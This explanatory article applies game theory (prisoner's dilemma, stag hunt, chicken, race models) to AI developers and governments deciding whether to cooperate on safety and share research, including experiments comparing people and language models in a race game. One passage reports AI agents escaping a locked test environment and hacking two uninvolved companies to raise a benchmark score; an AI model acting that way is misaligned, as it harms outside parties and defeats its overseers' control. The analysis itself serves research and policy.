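# Cooperation and rivalry among AI developers and governments on safety standards and research sharing

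## Shared and opposed interests among AI developers and governments

The companies that train the most capable AI models compete for customers, engineers, chips and prestige, and their governments compete for economic and military power. But mistakes by any of them can harm the others. A model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a weapon can hurt a rival as badly as the firm that built it. Competitors therefore agree on some common rules and share some safety research, which is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or escape from human control. They withhold whatever they think would make them lose their lead. Researchers usually study this mix of shared and opposed interests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

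### The players and their stakes

In the United States, the main developers, meaning companies that train their own advanced models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which let anyone download many of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a few months at most usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

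Governments regulate AI developers, buy from them and use them to compete with one another. Several have also set up public AI safety institutes to test advanced models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes don't sell models, but they answer to governments that want their own countries' industries to do well.

AI developers and governments can both gain a lot from leading. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says the first company to a new technology may get a larger share of the market, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent. For states, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds influence over standards, strategic leverage and military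 advantage. These gains are uncertain. Askell and colleagues note that a follower can benefit from the leader's research while contributing little, and that in other industries coming later has often turned out better.

The losses from an AI disaster would spread more widely than the gains from leading. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had any part in the test. A larger accident could lead to harsh regulation of every developer, and the worst accidents would do harm across borders. But the developer responsible would not bear the whole loss. Askell and colleagues observed that a company cannot pay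 out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. The public therefore has a stronger interest in avoiding a disaster than the firm that might cause it does.

### What rivals can share, and at what price

A developer that shares a research finding loses part of its lead if the method that makes a model safer also makes it more useful or cheaper to train. Rivals then benefit from research they did not fund, which economists call a spillover. Sharing a threat report, such as an account of how criminals got a model to write malicious code, gives away little of that lead but exposes the developer's own weaknesses and sometimes its customers' affairs. Large US developers share such reports through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing test results puts a developer's reputation at risk, because buyers, regulators and people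 considering a lawsuit may learn of a bad score.

Sharing access to a model puts its developer's secrets at risk, because someone who can question the model at length may collect its answers and train a cheaper model on them, a practice known as distillation. A common rule limits a company's freedom of action, including when the company would most like to cut corners. A testing requirement that a rich developer hardly notices may also delay a small one for months.

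*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an essay against a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms treaties are so rare. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected side. This conflict is worst where military and civilian uses look alike and are found throughout a society. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that AI in general fits that description and expects general AI arms control to fail. It is more hopeful about the largest training projects, because they need enormous data centers that outsiders can observe and that a state could keep physically separate from its military computing. Arms control for these projects becomes less likely to work if developers learn to spread one training run over many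 small sites.

### Mixed motives

Competition among AI developers and governments is what the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called a *mixed-motive game*. All of them prefer no catastrophe to a catastrophe, but each prefers its own lead to a rival's. In a two-player mixed-motive game, the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. Such a game falls between pure conflict, in which any outcome better for one player is worse for the other, and pure common interest, in which both players rank all outcomes the same way.

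"Winning" such a game means doing well by one's own values, not doing better than the other side. Schelling's example was a strike, which does not succeed by ruining the employer. In a later preface, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defense minister, who had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist but had assumed they were separable. In AI they are hard to separate because the same training run produces both the product and the hazard.

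Business writers have a related idea, *coopetition*, which Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularized in their book *Co-opetition* (1996). Firms cooperate to create more value and compete over how it is divided. For example, Toyota and PSA Peugeot Citroën shared the components of a small city car and sold three competing versions of it. A cartel differs because its purpose is to limit competition. The carmakers could see their savings in their accounts, whereas AI developers who cooperate on safety are mostly trying to prevent disasters, and the losses they avoid do not appear in any accounts.

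### Four games and their remedies

Mixed-motive games differ in how their payoffs are arranged, and the arrangement determines what kind of agreement can work. In each of the four tables below, both players have two options, and the payoffs are the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different positions. The row player's payoff comes first, and larger numbers are better. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

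In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two developers decide whether to finish their safety tests before a release.

| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both cut corners and get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both tested fully. Promising to test fully doesn't change this, because each side has a reason to break the promise. An enforced penalty of more than 2 for cutting corners makes full testing the better choice whatever the other side does.

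The **stag hunt** takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a small animal alone. Here, two states decide whether to build a system that both think is dangerous.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state wants to build if the other will hold back, but each will build if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one in three. Fear alone can prevent mutual restraint. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) quotes Schelling's example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about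 to. The remedy is assurance, such as inspections or visible restraint, and punishment is not strictly necessary.

In **chicken**, two states each threaten to put a poorly tested military AI system into service unless the other backs down.

| | B gives way | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A presses on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now the collision is the worst result for both sides. Each is therefore tempted to commit itself irrevocably to pressing on, so that the other has to yield, which is ruinous if both do it. If nothing settles who should yield, the game has an equilibrium in which each side presses on with probability 2/3, and they collide with probability 4/9. According to the Academy's paper, it helps to improve the loser's payoff as well as to limit the winner's. Raising the payoff for yielding alone from 1 to 2 lowers the probability that each side presses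 on to 1/2, and the probability of a collision to 1/4. A guaranteed share of the benefits for whoever comes second would raise this payoff, and so would threats that leave room to retreat.

Choosing a common testing standard fits the **battle of the sexes**, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
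|---|---|---|
| **A uses standard X** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses standard Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Two developers or governments can both gain from agreeing on a testing standard even if each prefers a different one, and once they have settled on either, neither wants to leave it. To settle on one, they need a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough that each expects the other to expect it. Thomas Schelling asked people to pick the same positive number as their partners without talking, and the most common choice was 1. For a testing standard, the focal point might be the draft already in use, or one from a body that neither side owns.

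*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, matches them to AI in much the same way. It pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, brinkmanship with chicken, and standard-setting with the battle of the sexes. Identifying the right game matters because inspections without penalties may be enough in a stag hunt but would not keep an agreement from failing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

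### When the game repeats

Rivals usually meet again, and that can rescue cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two developers play the first table round after round, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a player gives to a payoff one round later, between 0 and 1. Steady cooperation is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

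3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So a developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat. In 1959, Robert Aumann proved a far more general result for infinitely repeated games. Schelling had already suggested dividing one large exchange into many small ones when it would not otherwise be repeated. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of the black hamlet, a reef fish with both eggs and sperm, which lays a few eggs at a time and waits for its partner to do the same. Two laboratories could swap safety findings in the same way, risking little at each step.

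The result is fragile, and its weak points are all familiar in AI. One is that cheating can be hidden. If a rival notices it only after two rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least about 0.84. Another is false alarms, because under permanent retaliation a single mistaken accusation ends cooperation for good.

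Cooperation unravels when players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues argue that AI competition may have such an ending, because the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks) would end the game. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make safety look like a one-shot game. An ending at an unknown date does less harm. The discount factor is multiplied by the chance that the game continues, so players with δ = 0.9 can still cooperate as long as they put the chance of the race ending in any one round below about 44 percent. Cooperation therefore gets harder as developers come to believe that they are close to artificial general intelligence.

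Cooperation is also harder to sustain among more firms. In the Academy's example, n identical firms together keep the price high, and any one of them can undercut the rest and take the whole market for a single round. Cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six.

### Which game is AI competition?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, as Fortune (2026) reported. They said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, which Axios called the classic prisoner's dilemma. But companies in a stag hunt would also be unwilling to slow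 down alone. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would speed up even when it knew that all the others had slowed down.

Abraham and colleagues turned that question into a formula for two countries. The first to reach general AI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other stays careful, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, the extra risk imposes an expected harm c on both. Accelerating alone therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain exceeds c and a stag hunt when it is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the harm at less than 12 and a stag hunt if they estimate it at more. The prisoner's dilemma reading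 is most convincing for companies, which would keep most of the gain from leading while the rest of the world suffered most of the harm.

There is a good case for treating rivalry between states as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing foolish. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and even under control it would give enormous power to the few people who ran it. The essay's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for the side left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The weakest assumption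 is the payoff of 2 for racing alone, since a government that believed it could win safely would value that outcome much more highly.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that if a safe win is worth W and doom is a loss of D, building against a rival who has stopped is a bad bet once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad. The harm of losing the race does not affect this calculation, because a rival who has stopped cannot win. A commenter objected that a leader who hoped fast progress would defeat aging might set W very high.

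Whether rivals share an interest in restraint may also depend on how close the race is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Both pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough. If they think it would be less bad, both race, especially when they are nearly tied. Between these extremes, the model produces a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, and a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the team acknowledges that the room for a mutual pause looks limited at present. If the same logic applies to companies, American developers a few months apart are in about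 the worst position for restraint.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a single racer already creates all of the shared danger, so holding back once a rival is racing does not improve safety. They note that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. With the numbers above, it becomes chicken if the first racer lowers everyone's payoff by less than 12 and the second lowers it by a further amount greater than 12. That is plausible for a military standoff, where two hastily deployed systems might react to each other.

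Some writers doubt that states are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing toward superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organizations tied to the United States. It warns that China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold. The two countries would then be in a stag hunt in which fear prevents cooperation that both would prefer. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race as mainly among US companies. Some evidence points the other way, since Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's roadmap is not national policy, but a nervous rival may act before learning whether China's government shares the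 goal.

Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Pausing first is sensible if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would gain by continuing to build during the pause.

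## Models of a race in which safety costs speed

In a two-by-two game, each player chooses once between caution and speed. Real developers decide how much caution to take, depending on how far ahead or behind they think they are. Several models of AI races add these details, and in two recent experiments, people and language models played one of the modeled races.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than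 causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The maximum µ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so it rarely changes who wins when µ is large and the teams are usually far apart.

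Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. The authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If n teams all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth e times the safety level. But its own AI also becomes riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

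safety × e/µ = 1/n, so safety = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, both choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the biggest risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the second team. Any more caution would tempt the second team to reduce its own safety and overtake. With enmity at its maximum of 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

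| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, µ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Five teams, µ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, µ = 4** | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Knowing more about one's rivals can therefore raise the danger. When capabilities are private, a careless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a careless winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close. But if enmity and µ are both low, private capabilities are more dangerous. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with public capabilities and 56 percent with private ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share information in such cases and keep it secret in the others, though they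 admitted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

More teams usually mean more danger, and *Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging groups to merge. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ). A larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by doing something unsafe, and passing an unknown threshold threatens the survival of them all. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The case for mergers therefore depends on whether a disaster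 would come from one winner's carelessness or from crossing a limit that all the players share.

Enmity, e, is how much worse a team considers being beaten than winning, divided by how much worse it considers a disaster than winning. If a team thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as being beaten, e is 0.1, however much it dislikes its rival. For two teams with µ = 1 and public capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 percent to about 10 percent. Evidence that a disaster would be terrible for everyone can therefore reduce the risk, as can friendlier relations between the teams.

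### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state with a given lead in score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader is sure to win and the model of Armstrong and colleagues reappears.

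In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, and a race in which states don't know their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. The models differ on the effect of openness between rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In their worked example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

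They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead when it launched Sputnik in 1957, and proving this started a space race. The cases show how the model works but do not test it, because they were chosen with their outcomes already known.

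Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily on the project. Today the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart and publish their models' test scores, so each has a good idea of how advanced the others are. That is reassuring if a few months' lead brings a temporary rise in sales, but dangerous if it could settle who controls the technology.

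The laggard's hostility toward the leader also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work shows that a wide gap between the two lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If so, helping a friendly rival catch up could raise the risk, and so could leaving a hostile one far behind.

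### When safe play spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divided the race into rounds. In each round, two developers choose SAFE or UNSAFE and share the income from their products in proportion to their speed. The matrix shows what the row developer earns in one round.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) + f × b − c |
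| **UNSAFE** | (1 − f) × s × b/(s + 1) | (1 − f²) × b/2 |

Here b is the total income available in the round, c is the cost of safety precautions, and s is the speed of an UNSAFE developer when a SAFE one has speed 1. The probability that people discover the unsafe work and stop using the product for that round is f.

In the bottom left cell, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, an UNSAFE developer moves at 1.5 against its SAFE rival's 1, so it takes 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, of the income of 4, which gives it 2.4. If there is a 60 percent chance of discovery, it keeps that 2.4 only 40 percent of the time and expects 0.96, slightly less than the 1 it would earn by playing SAFE. With no chance of discovery, SAFE earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while UNSAFE earns 2.4 and 2. UNSAFE then earns more whatever the rival does, and two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE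 ones.

Accidents change this, because a developer that always plays UNSAFE has probability r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. Whoever finishes the race first also wins a large prize. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

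In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two SAFE developers split the prize. Two UNSAFE developers also split it and reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Everyone is better off if all play SAFE when 1 > s(1 − r), or r > 1 − 1/s. But developers copy safe play only if it earns more than unsafe play. Against an even mix of rivals, a SAFE developer gets half the prize when its rival is SAFE and nothing when its rival is UNSAFE. An UNSAFE developer gets the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, which is three times as much on average before accounting for speed and risk. Safe play therefore spreads only when r > 1 − 1/(3s).

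For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If r is below 0.33, forcing developers to play SAFE leaves them worse off, because they lose more from delay than they gain from avoiding accidents. If r is between the thresholds, unsafe play spreads although everyone would be better off without it, so regulation helps. If r is above 0.78, developers learn to play SAFE anyway and regulation changes little. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because one careless developer is enough to win the race. This result agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, but not with Polborn, on the effect of adding developers.

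In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. With the same numbers and no chance of discovery, it is best for everyone to play SAFE only if r is above 0.5. But developers who copy their rival's last move can sustain safe play when r is above 0.25, since a careless developer soon faces careless rivals. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers can be more cautious than is good for them, and the authors conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

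This advice leaves out harm to people outside the race, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also tried a version in which an UNSAFE developer's accident lowers its SAFE rival's payoff, and the thresholds for the short race stayed the same. But the SAFE rival has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose. Counting harm to the public would still lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help, perhaps by a lot.

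### What people do in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and told each pair to imagine running competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs in each round were the 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 worked out above. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

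Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers planned to compare 60 with 90 percent and later added the 10 percent group.

Participants played Unsafe in 64.0 percent of rounds after the first when the maximum risk was 10 percent, in 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and in 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The planned comparison found no difference. The researchers also expected people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task to play Unsafe more often, but they did not.

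The prize explains part of this. In a nine-round race, two players who are always Safe expect 59 points each. Playing Unsafe just once is enough to beat an always-Safe rival outright and earn 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of losing those points, and so expects 99.4 on average. A high maximum risk therefore greatly reduces the expected score of a player who is always Unsafe, but only slightly reduces that of a player who is Unsafe once.

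The opponent's last move was a better guide. Among players who had just played Safe and were at an average distance from their opponent, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of Unsafe play were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

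### What language models do in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave language models the same two-player game, with the same rules and three levels of maximum risk. They compared 420 player records, 60 from each of seven models, with the records of 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. The next table gives the rounded percentage of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk for the five models with published figures. Its first row gives the prediction from a version of Han and colleagues' simulation in which players reliably copy whatever earns more. The figures for people leave out the first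 round.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| **People** | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Neither people nor these five models showed the collapse in unsafe play that the simulation predicts at 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their human results better by letting the simulated players make many more mistakes, but a simulation with that much noise explains less.

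The largest difference, which averages hide, is that people's play varied far more than the models'. A program that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Claude Opus 5 stayed within two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. When Pham and colleagues' instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

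These results are a poor guide to how AI systems would behave if they ran a real developer. Five of the seven models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier". It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers checked understanding in detail only for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. The human results are more informative, but they are also an uncertain guide to real companies, because the players were pairs of strangers playing for a few pounds, with no lawyers, investors or customers.

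### Which assumptions matter most

Much of the danger in all of these races comes from the prize that goes to the winner. In the short race of Han and colleagues, if better methods cut the speed advantage of unsafe work from 50 percent to 10 percent, it becomes best for everyone to play SAFE once r is above 0.09. Safe play still doesn't spread until r is above 0.70, because even a tiny speed advantage wins the whole prize. Reducing the speed lost to safety would therefore do little by itself in a winner-takes-all race. It would do more in a market where several developers can stay in business, as they do now.

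The models also differ over whom an accident harms. In the human experiment, it harms only the careless winner. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but only the winner can cause it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worked out what happens if the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. Each state then relies partly on the other's caution and takes less care itself. If enmity is total, no state knows its own or its rival's capability, and both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, provided the maximum of 1 doesn't constrain either choice. AI developers are closer to the case where both sides' precautions matter, since any of them can have a serious accident before anyone has won.

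The third simplification in these models is that a given amount of safety always slows a developer by the same amount. Research can reduce that slowdown, and a rival that receives the findings may use them to be safer or to go faster. This simplification also leaves out the choice of when to slow down, which the economists Fudenberg and Koh have modeled.

### Markets, courts and reputations

Askell and colleagues point out that companies in many industries invest in safety without an agreement with their rivals. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish companies or keep their products off the market. A developer under these pressures may find it worthwhile to invest in safety even if its rivals are careless.

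The matrix of Han and colleagues includes some of these pressures. Market pressure is represented by f, the probability that people discover unsafe work and turn away from the product. Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm it does to others. Reputation carries the punishment over from one product to the next, so it does little to deter a developer that believes its next model will win the race.

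Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough for AI. Customers often cannot tell how safe a system is, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. Regulators may know much less about a new technology than the companies that make it, and courts can act only after the harm is done.

Where the pressures fall short, companies have to cooperate, and Askell and colleagues name five things that make this more likely. One is trust that the others will cooperate too. The other four correspond to the payoffs in a two-by-two game: more to gain if everyone is careful, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from exploiting careful rivals, and more to lose if everyone is careless. Changing the payoffs usually takes laws, contracts or money. Trust can sometimes improve simply when a company learns that its rivals are more careful than it had assumed, so Askell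 and colleagues recommend correcting such mistakes. The experiment with people gives this recommendation some support, since participants' choices were more closely related to their opponent's last move than to the level of risk.

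## When giving safety research to a rival pays

A developer that finds a way to make its models safer can keep the method secret or share it with rivals. Even a purely selfish developer gains by sharing it if protection from a rival's disaster is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

### A simple rule for sharing

As an illustration, suppose that a developer gains by sharing a finding when

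d × L > e × V.

Here d is the drop in the chance that the rival causes a disaster, and L is the giver's loss if it does. The letter e, which earlier stood for enmity, is now the drop in the giver's chance of leading, and V is the value of leading.

If d is 0.5 percentage points and L is 1,000, the developer gains 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 by sharing. If e is 3 points and V is 100, it loses 0.03 × 100 = 3, so it should share. But suppose the rival gives up 0.3 points of the added safety to go faster. Only 0.2 points remain, so the gain falls to 2 and the developer does better to withhold the finding. A faster rival is also harder to beat, so the loss may rise above 3.

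These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure d or e so precisely. The rule still shows why developers may share less than the public would like. If L is only 500, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, the gain in the first example falls to 2.5 and the company keeps the finding to itself. The public would still want the company to share it, unless the public cared a great deal about which company led.

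Making leading less valuable can encourage sharing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to give good causes a large part of any enormous profits from AI. If all the rivals pledged half of the prize, V would fall from 100 to 50 and the cost of sharing from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2 that remained after the rival sped up. L would fall too, but only slightly if the developer thought the donations far better than a disaster. The proposed pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed, so no company has to fear being bound alone. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to break its word.

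### When the rival spends safety on speed

*Risk compensation* occurs when people respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk. The forum essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Evidence for it is especially strong in NASCAR racing, but many studies in other fields found little or none.

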